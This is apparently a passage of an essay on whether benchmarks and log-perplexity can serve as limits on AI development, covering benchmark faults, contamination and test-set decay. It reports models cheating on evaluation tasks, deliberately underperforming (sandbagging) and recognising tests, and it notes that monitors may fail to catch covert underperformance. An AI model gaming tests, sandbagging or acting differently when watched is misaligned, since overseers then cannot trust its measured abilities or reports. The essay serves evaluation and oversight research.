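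Developers can also read the word "pass" narrowly. On one customer-service benchmark, the scoring rubric required the model to refuse certain requests for changes. Claude Opus 4.5 found an indirect way to make the changes, and the benchmark scored this as a failure. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic calling this "creative problem solving" of the kind its customers had praised. Under a completion criterion, Anthropic would have had good reason to accept the failing score instead. An auditor could have experts review a sample of failures as carefully as the passes. The experts would still have to decide whether a clever solution that breaks the spirit of the instructions is a success, and in this case either answer is reasonable.

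Leaving the listed skills out of training is the hardest method to object to. Claude Opus 5 was substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board, with the largest gains in coding, computer use and long office tasks. It was comparatively weak at offensive hacking and biological threats, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. This makes sense as a safety measure because it makes the model less useful to an attacker. But a developer whose criterion listed only hacking and biology tasks could train this way indefinitely, making each model stronger at everything else without ever meeting the criterion.

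An auditor could respond by fine-tuning the model on the missing skills to see how quickly it learns them. If it learns them within a week, the low score offered little protection. But the auditor would then have to guard a dangerous model, and few people would want this experiment run often for biological weapons.

There is no well-documented public case of a developer deliberately lowering a model's score to stay under a threshold. This is only weakly reassuring, because developers have had little reason to do so: no major developer has worked under a completion criterion, and most pause triggers don't set a score to stay under. Careless testing is also hard to distinguish from dishonest testing. By contrast, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had firm proof that the model was at the Critical level.

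### Pushing the score up

The evidence for inflated scores is much better, and some of the inflation involves no cheating. OpenAI notes that HealthBench, its test of medical answers, can reward long answers because they have more chances to mention something on the marking sheet. On the professional version of the test, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, though the prompts don't mention this. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the deduction lowers its score from 57.2 to 51.8. Astra's answers were shorter, and its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7.

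The length adjustment is a scoring rule fixed in advance, and it works because someone had already noticed the problem. It also relies on a guess about how much length is worth. With a pass mark of 55, GPT-5.5 would pass before the adjustment and fail after it, so the choice of 1.47 points could determine whether the company kept building.

Training aimed at the listed tasks is harder to correct for. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says that developers spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and sample answers for the exact abilities that benchmarks measure. Patel takes this as a sign that the models of the time could not learn on the job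 as people do. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argues that human workers don't need a new training programme for each small task they take on.

A model trained this way has real skills, and a pass is worth having if the maintenance developer's customers bring it only the kinds of job it has practised. But Patel admits that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. A developer that had promised to stop once its model could do the impressive things Gemini 3 can do would have met its criterion without getting what it wanted. Patel concludes that some moving of the goalposts is justified. A developer would have to use the reopening rule to change a completion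 criterion in this way, and one that simply wants to continue can make the same argument.

Researchers have little advice on how to train against a measure without spoiling it. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) examined 74 papers that measured some extra requirement of an AI system, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the score, but 59 papers gave no recommendation on how to use such scores during development. Roth and colleagues expect regulation to strengthen the incentive to follow specifications narrowly. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that meets the official technical standards is presumed to meet the law's requirements unless someone shows otherwise. If lawmakers adopted a list of tasks as a legal limit, a company could gain as much from failing a few of them as it now gains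 from passing.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data, also raises scores. A model with internet access can also find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic found this with Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can track down obscure facts on the web. An improved detection method flagged three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In the multi-agent run, the method flagged 11. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got 8 right.

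If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, it would have underestimated the model. The effect here was tiny, but a developer could use contamination as an excuse after an unwelcome pass, searching for leaks far more thoroughly than it would after a failure and striking out enough questions to bring the score back below the threshold. The criterion should require developers to rerun disputed questions and to do the same search for leaks whatever the result.

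Private tasks, which the judge keeps secret until the test, prevent most of these leaks. But outsiders can't check whether secret tasks are fair, and have to trust the judge. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer may see the tasks the first time anyone uses them. Even without seeing them, the developer can train the model on thousands of similar jobs.

### The cheating model

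METR's (2026) test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in June, is the best example of how much a scoring rule can matter. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

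The table compares METR's three results with a limit of 334 hours, which is the two months of working time in the red line proposed on LessWrong. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles every four months.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Share of the 334-hour limit | Time left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3% | 19 to 20 months |
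| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 21% | 9 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | At least 81% | About a month at most |

The same model, on the same attempts, is either more than a year and a half from the limit or practically there, depending on how cheating attempts are treated. Discarding them, as the middle row does, is not a sensible compromise because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The interval therefore runs from 4 percent of the limit to 34 times the limit.

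METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This judgement seems reasonable, but an auditor who had to announce a pass or a fail on the 334-hour limit would have relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

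METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is right for an ordinary benchmark, since a model shouldn't get credit for work it didn't do. Under a completion criterion, however, the rule can prolong development by understating what the model can do. Suppose a model could honestly complete 170 of the 200 maintenance jobs, but cheats on 30 of those because cheating is quicker. The auditor counts 140 successes, and the developer keeps building. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat, so a developer could get a lower score by leaving its instructions vague.

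If cheating counts as success, a model that can't do the jobs may end the company's work by finding the answers to the tests. Counting cheating would make more sense for a list of dangers, because a model that can get around a test's rules has shown some skill at breaking into things, which is one of the abilities such a list should include.

An auditor could close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If the result still depends on how the cheating is treated, the criterion could require the lower figure for wanted abilities and the higher one for dangerous ones. By the higher figure, GPT-5.6 Sol might already have reached the 334-hour limit, since "over 270" has no upper bound. A good side effect would be a strong incentive for the developer to train its models not to cheat. But loopholes can be hard to find, and setting the rule beforehand doesn't guarantee a usable answer. METR had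 a standard rule before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and still wouldn't vouch for the 11.3 hours that the rule produced.

### Models that recognise a test

So far the developer has done the gaming, but a model might also underperform on its own initiative. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early experiments on sandbagging. In the first, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions whose correct answers might provide dangerous information, and it did, although it clearly knew the correct answers. In the second, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning.

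The second experiment resembles a completion criterion because a high score had a consequence that the model had been given a reason to avoid. A real criterion might supply a similar reason. A model that had absorbed a preference for continued AI progress from public text could also learn there that passing would end that progress, giving it a reason to underperform. A model with the opposite preference would try its hardest to pass. This is speculative, and in both experiments the researchers provided the motive. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found sandbagging among the covert behaviours of leading models that had not been instructed to behave that way, but the researchers had built situations in which it would be useful.

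A model that underperforms only on tests has to recognise when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best. The result shows that models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, but it doesn't measure how often they think about the question unprompted.

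Other studies count how often models bring up being tested on their own. Apollo and OpenAI compared early and late versions of a model from an experimental training run that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model reasoned explicitly about being tested rose from 2.0 to 20.6 percent. OpenAI has since described a similar increase during capability training in o3 and newer models.

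The figures for 2026 are higher still. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 percent of samples at its highest reasoning setting and 41.1 percent at its second-highest, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at that second setting. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did. These rates come from different tests, so they can't be read as a single trend. They may also understate how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic's analysis suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 often does this, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

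A model that recognises a test will not necessarily fail it on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models complied at noticeably different rates when they thought they were being watched. Anthropic saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. But Apollo showed experimentally that reasoning about being tested made o3 less likely to act covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

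Nearly all of this evidence concerns tests of how models behave, and much less is known about tests of what they can do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If that holds, the problem is worse for a list of dangers than for the maintenance developer's list, because a request to plan an attack on a power grid looks like a test to almost anyone, while two hundred real repair jobs look like ordinary work.

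One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI replayed some 54,000 of its staff's past coding tasks, with Astra writing a new final turn for each. Another model compared each replay with the original and mistook the replay for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models.

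Another option is to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being caught by OpenAI's monitors. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Training models not to deceive helps, but it may also teach them to spot tests. Training by Apollo and OpenAI cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the share of samples in which o3 reasoned about being tested rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent.

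Fine-tuning remains the most direct remedy for a model hiding an ability, because the model has to keep hiding it while it is rewarded for good answers. This relies on the model being unable to resist the training too, which is probably a safe assumption for today's models but less safe for much stronger ones.

### What outside testers can see

An independent judge would prevent the crudest gaming, but only if it had enough access and was free to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says the staff were checking for confidential details and that their review changed none of its conclusions. It acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

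That arrangement is tolerable for a report that readers can weigh alongside other evidence, but it would not work for a completion criterion. The auditor's announcement ends the developer's work, so a developer that could delay the announcement could keep working. The contract would have to let the auditor publish a pass or a fail without the developer's approval, and limit the developer's review to trade secrets in the supporting details.

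The auditor would still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning, and METR needed both. Apollo had no access to that model's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Evaluators who work inside a company would see more. They would need at least a complete list of the models it has trained, because an auditor who sees only the model the developer submits can't tell whether a stronger one exists.

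## How long does a fixed task set stay meaningful?

An old task set can make a completion criterion unreliable even if the developer is honest and the auditor is well placed. High scores alone don't make it unreliable. Saturation makes a benchmark useless for ranking models, but a completion criterion has to work only once, and a developer whose model scores near the maximum has finished.

A task set can become less meaningful over time in three ways. A model may pass it without being dangerous, or without being able to do the work the developer wanted, which leads the developer to rewrite the set. The tasks may turn out to be faulty. Or the set may contain too few hard tasks to measure the latest models.

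### How quickly hard benchmarks fell

The table covers four benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the research-level part of Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and Epoch AI describes it in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Its September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the two SWE-bench tests, models repair or extend real software. The scores on these tests come from two OpenAI audits, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

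| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between | What happened to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months | ARC Prize added a second harness, which gave 99.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months | OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken |
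| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 80.9% (February 2026) | 6 months | OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it |

The 5 percent comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Progress from there was uneven. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems (13 percent) in late 2025, and a few months later GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent. GPT-6 Astra then missed only one of the 41 scored problems in the corrected set, which also has two public problems that don't count towards the score. A developer that saw the 13 percent in late 2025 and planned on several more years of work would have had less than one year.

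A low first score is weak evidence that a test will last, because people who build hard benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers fields such as chip design, biology and AI research, and the best model scored 12 percent. Harder task sets can still be written, but a developer that used this one to define completion shouldn't count on it lasting for years.

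The same model also does not lead on every benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra came last in OpenAI's own comparison on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. A developer that had chosen that exam as its completion criterion would have found its newest flagship further from completion than the other models in the comparison.

### Passing too early

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a saturated score would not prove AGI. It did expect that even a model that solved the games would probably still need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. But in September, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

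Suppose a developer had promised in March to stop once a model needed fewer moves than the median person on nine levels out of ten. The best score was then 0.5 percent, so the threshold would have looked distant, but it was reached in six months. The developer could then have argued that the games were the wrong test because they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize gives the same reasons for not calling Astra an AGI. However, OpenAI put Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity that same month. Keeping the promise would therefore have stopped a dangerous model at about the right time, either by luck or because playing games and hacking both depend on the common factor behind most benchmark scores.

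Criteria that list wanted abilities can also be met too early. Citing The Information's account of METR's latest results, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents inside the company completed only 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that take four to eight. A model could therefore meet a criterion of "half of all week-long jobs" on METR's tasks while failing most research tasks that take two to eight hours at the company that built it.

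The two measurements use different tasks and methods, so the gap is only a rough estimate. Part of it may come from how METR times people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers know less about a task's background than someone doing similar work in their own job, so they probably take longer. But other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* All six, including the two that lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

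In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes the gap to a bias in how people select tasks. A benchmark with automatic scoring needs tasks with a clear right answer, and much real work has none. This is a good reason to doubt that such a benchmark represents what people want AI to do. It is less reassuring about danger, because an attacker often gets equally clear feedback on whether an exploit works.

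Automatic scoring also helps explain why tasks become outdated so quickly. Developers can train models directly on anything a computer can check, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes. METR's November update therefore includes some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Tasks like this will probably stay meaningful longer, but the result depends on the opinion of METR's staff. A developer with its business at stake could dispute that opinion far more easily than a failed software test.

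### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it passes. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in at least 82 of them (59.4 percent).

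In 49 of these problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score 83.6 percent. If the pass mark had been 85 percent, a model could probably have passed only by remembering some of the original repairs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's later release notes.

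OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too, later in 2026. In one review, AI agents and a researcher who made the final judgement classed 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken. In another, software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249. OpenAI concluded that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An earlier independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. Even careful reviewers therefore disagree about which tasks to remove, so whether a developer close to its pass mark has finished could depend on whose list the auditor uses.

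If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible partly because some tests check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which led the ranking service Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark before OpenAI did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

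These faults can make a pass mark harder or easier to reach than the developer intended. Suppose 30 of the 200 maintenance jobs are faulty and the pass mark is 160. If the tests for all 30 reject correct solutions, a model has to complete 160 of the other 170 jobs, or 94 percent, when the developer meant to require 80 percent. If the tests for all 30 accept any solution, the model needs only 130 of the 170, or 76 percent. Vague and misleading instructions have the same effect as overly strict tests, because a model that follows them fails.

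In June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That is a fairly good result for a benchmark. If the benchmark were used as a completion criterion, however, a correction could push an existing model over the pass mark, and the developer would have to stop because of an ability the model already had. Because the developer would otherwise dispute this, a criterion should specify in advance that corrected scores apply to models already tested.

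Audits also find some faults more easily than others. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. Tests that accept incomplete solutions are more likely to turn up in problems that models pass, so auditors who look only at failures will mostly make corrections that raise scores.

AI is making audits easier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and OpenAI used agents in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. Many faults will therefore come to light only once models can find them, which may be about when the models approach the pass mark.

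### Running out of hard tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to measure the model's 50% time horizon. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, and that METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long at the time.

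Five tasks are too few to reliably distinguish a good model from a much better one. A model that completes such tasks half the time has a 19 percent chance of completing at least four of the five. One that completes them 80 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance of completing three or fewer.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. He also calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.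 If horizons double every four months, that is nearly five months of progress.

His estimates of the doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR can therefore measure models' rate of improvement more reliably than their current time horizon. That suits a limit on the speed of progress, but a criterion such as "stop at 334 hours" depends on measuring the horizon itself.

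The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and METR keeps doing so. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November update, which adds much longer tasks. But long tasks are slow to prepare. If three people each attempted 50 tasks of 334 hours, they would work about 50,000 hours in total, or 25 working years. METR already relies on expert estimates for some tasks without reliable human times, and it would probably have to do so for most tasks of that length.

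*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with longer tasks to produce a rough estimate. That's reasonable for a forecast, but nobody should end a company's work based on hypothetical tests.

Developers can raise a task set's ceiling by using unsolved problems. FrontierMath Erdős, announced in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. People or AI systems have already solved 17. No answers existed to leak when the test began, and the hardest problems may remain unsolved for decades. But nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem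 is until someone solves it, so a developer that set its pass mark at 50 of the 68 would be guessing at how hard that mark is to reach.

When fixed tests stop being informative, a developer can also measure how fast its own research is progressing. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is two years of progress in one year, and its safety reports now estimate the speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi cites estimates of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 report and about 1.7 times from a Haiku model's report. METR checked Anthropic's August claim that its models were still below the threshold. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, and its best guess was that progress was about twice the earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3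 times.

This is much closer to what people worry about than a coding test is, but the range extends well to either side of the threshold. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up AI had caused, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. And the investigation still needed benchmarks, because one of METR's main pieces of evidence was the test scores of every model Anthropic had built. (Pachocki claims that a measure of text prediction would age better than tests like these.)

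### The same tasks, two scores

A fixed task set can also become less meaningful when the harness changes. On the same day, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

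The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's features enabled and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent, well above its best score on the standard harness. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had found something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks earlier, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

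With a pass mark of 90 percent, Astra fails on the standard harness, where it scored 62.7 percent, and passes on the other, where it scored 99.9. ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on that harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7. Many reports compared it with the 99.9 instead, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same.

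A completion criterion is instead meant to establish what the developer has built. If customers can use the better harness, the higher score is the right one. A criterion that froze the harness in March 2026 would have missed that score, so the rule should require the best harness available on the day of the test.

### Freezing the list or revising it

Suppose a developer had promised in 2025 to stop trying to improve its models' coding once one scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had just passed that mark when OpenAI declared the benchmark unfit in February 2026. If the developer had followed OpenAI's advice to switch to SWE-bench Pro and kept the same pass mark, a model could have reached it before OpenAI found that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Both times, the developer would have had a sound reason to throw out the result soon after a model passed.

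A frozen list would have made the developer stop at the first passing score, even though that score partly reflected memorization. A list open to revision would have let the developer continue, perhaps indefinitely, since someone can nearly always find another fault in the list. Freezing seems better when the list covers dangerous capabilities, because an unnecessary stop does less harm than a missed one. When the list covers capabilities the developer wants, a developer that has to stop before achieving them will probably break its promise to stop.

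One compromise is to hold tasks in reserve. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the original private set, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a leak would produce the opposite pattern. The held-back problems were useful for checking for a leak, but there were too few to support a pass mark, because 11 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 34 to 74 percent.

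Reserve tasks don't solve the other problems that make a task set less meaningful over time. If the same people write them to the same standard, they will contain the same kinds of fault as the original tasks. If they are no harder than the originals, models will saturate both sets at the same time. A useful reserve would need harder tasks as well as new ones, and outside experts should check them all before anyone knows how the next model will score.

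Another compromise is to let outsiders revise the task list. Epoch, METR and ARC Prize revise their own tests, and none of them profits when a developer keeps building. But they want to tell the newest models apart, so they replace easy tasks with harder ones. ARC Prize says that its benchmarks must advance as AI does. That policy is right for a benchmark, but under a completion criterion it would keep making completion harder to reach. The outsiders would need instructions to repair the list without making it harder.

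They could do this by running the same models on both versions and setting the new pass mark so that a model that just passed the old version would just pass the new one. FrontierMath's broadly unchanged rankings suggest this can work. They would have to do it before the old version saturates, because two models that both score 99 percent on that version may score very differently on the new one.

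A stricter rule would allow only changes that make the criterion easier to meet. The developer could lower the pass mark or add an alternative test that would also count as completion, but it could never raise the mark or remove a test that a model had passed. This would prevent the developer from delaying completion by changing the criterion. It would also have allowed Epoch's corrections, since they raised scores.

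But the rule would block some legitimate corrections to a test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, and 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze. The rebuilt test is probably a better guide to how well Astra attacks software it hasn't seen before, but a developer under this rule couldn't adopt it. The rule also wouldn't restrain a start-up that wants to announce success, because the start-up could lower the pass mark until its model passed.

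In a workable version, the developer could tighten a list of dangers at any time but would need outsiders to approve any loosening. A looser list would apply only to models that hadn't yet been tested. A pass under the old list would stand even if an audit later found faults, and the developer would have to use the reopening rule to challenge it. In the example with 200 maintenance jobs, that could mean waiting three years because of a broken test. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to pay for a thorough audit before testing the first model.

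## Would a measure without tasks make a better limit?

Pachocki's proposed limit would avoid broken tests and arguments over repairing them, because its main measure, log-perplexity, involves no tasks. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Developers already track it, usually under the name "loss".

### How log-perplexity works

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Researchers then test it on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data. At every position the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the researchers record the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If the text has N tokens and these probabilities are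 p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and the score rises as those probabilities fall.

Suppose a line of code has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, 2.15. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

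In base 2, the same three tokens have a log-perplexity of 1.11, but their perplexity is still 2.15. Researchers usually report loss in natural logarithms, and the conversions below assume that OpenAI does too. A shared limit would have to state the base, because a log-perplexity of 0.76 means a perplexity of 2.14 in natural logarithms and 1.69 in base 2.

Prediction is also a form of compression, and a better predictor needs fewer bits to store the same text. The model gave the whole line a probability of 0.1 (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8), so a program that used its predictions could store the line in about 3.3 bits.

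A limit based on loss has advantages over one based on a task set. Nobody has to write an answer key, choose a harness or decide whether cheating counts as success. The measurement can also be more precise. If the error on a single token has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the tokens are independent, a million tokens determine the average to within about 0.003. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so a real test needs more text, but text is easy to get. By comparison, a test of 200 maintenance jobs has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. A developer can also measure loss while a model is still training, so it could stop a run just short of the limit.

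### Pachocki's case

OpenAI published Pachocki's post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026. In his simplified account, a company builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model, and then draws out the model's latent abilities with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). On this view, the surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and OpenAI has tracked its pretraining progress with the same kind of measurement for years.

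The table shows the values he gives, measured on OpenAI's own code.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity, if the logarithms are natural | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could converse fluently |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4, which could reason usefully step by step |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further "transformative capabilities", which he can't name |

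Pachocki expects loss to remain useful longer than task benchmarks. Testing GPT-2 on most modern benchmarks would make little sense, and models had largely saturated the benchmarks from GPT-2's time by the time of GPT-4. Loss keeps falling as long as prediction improves, and he argues that lowering it has consistently made models more intelligent.

His urgency comes from what he saw in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it switched to the model at 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. He thinks pretraining research could speed up in a similar way as soon as 2027, with AI finding much better ways to train AI. He doubts research on monitoring and alignment would keep up. He also expects stronger models to recognise tests more often, which would weaken the audits that developers now rely on.

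He therefore wants the common limit to hold until monitoring catches up. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

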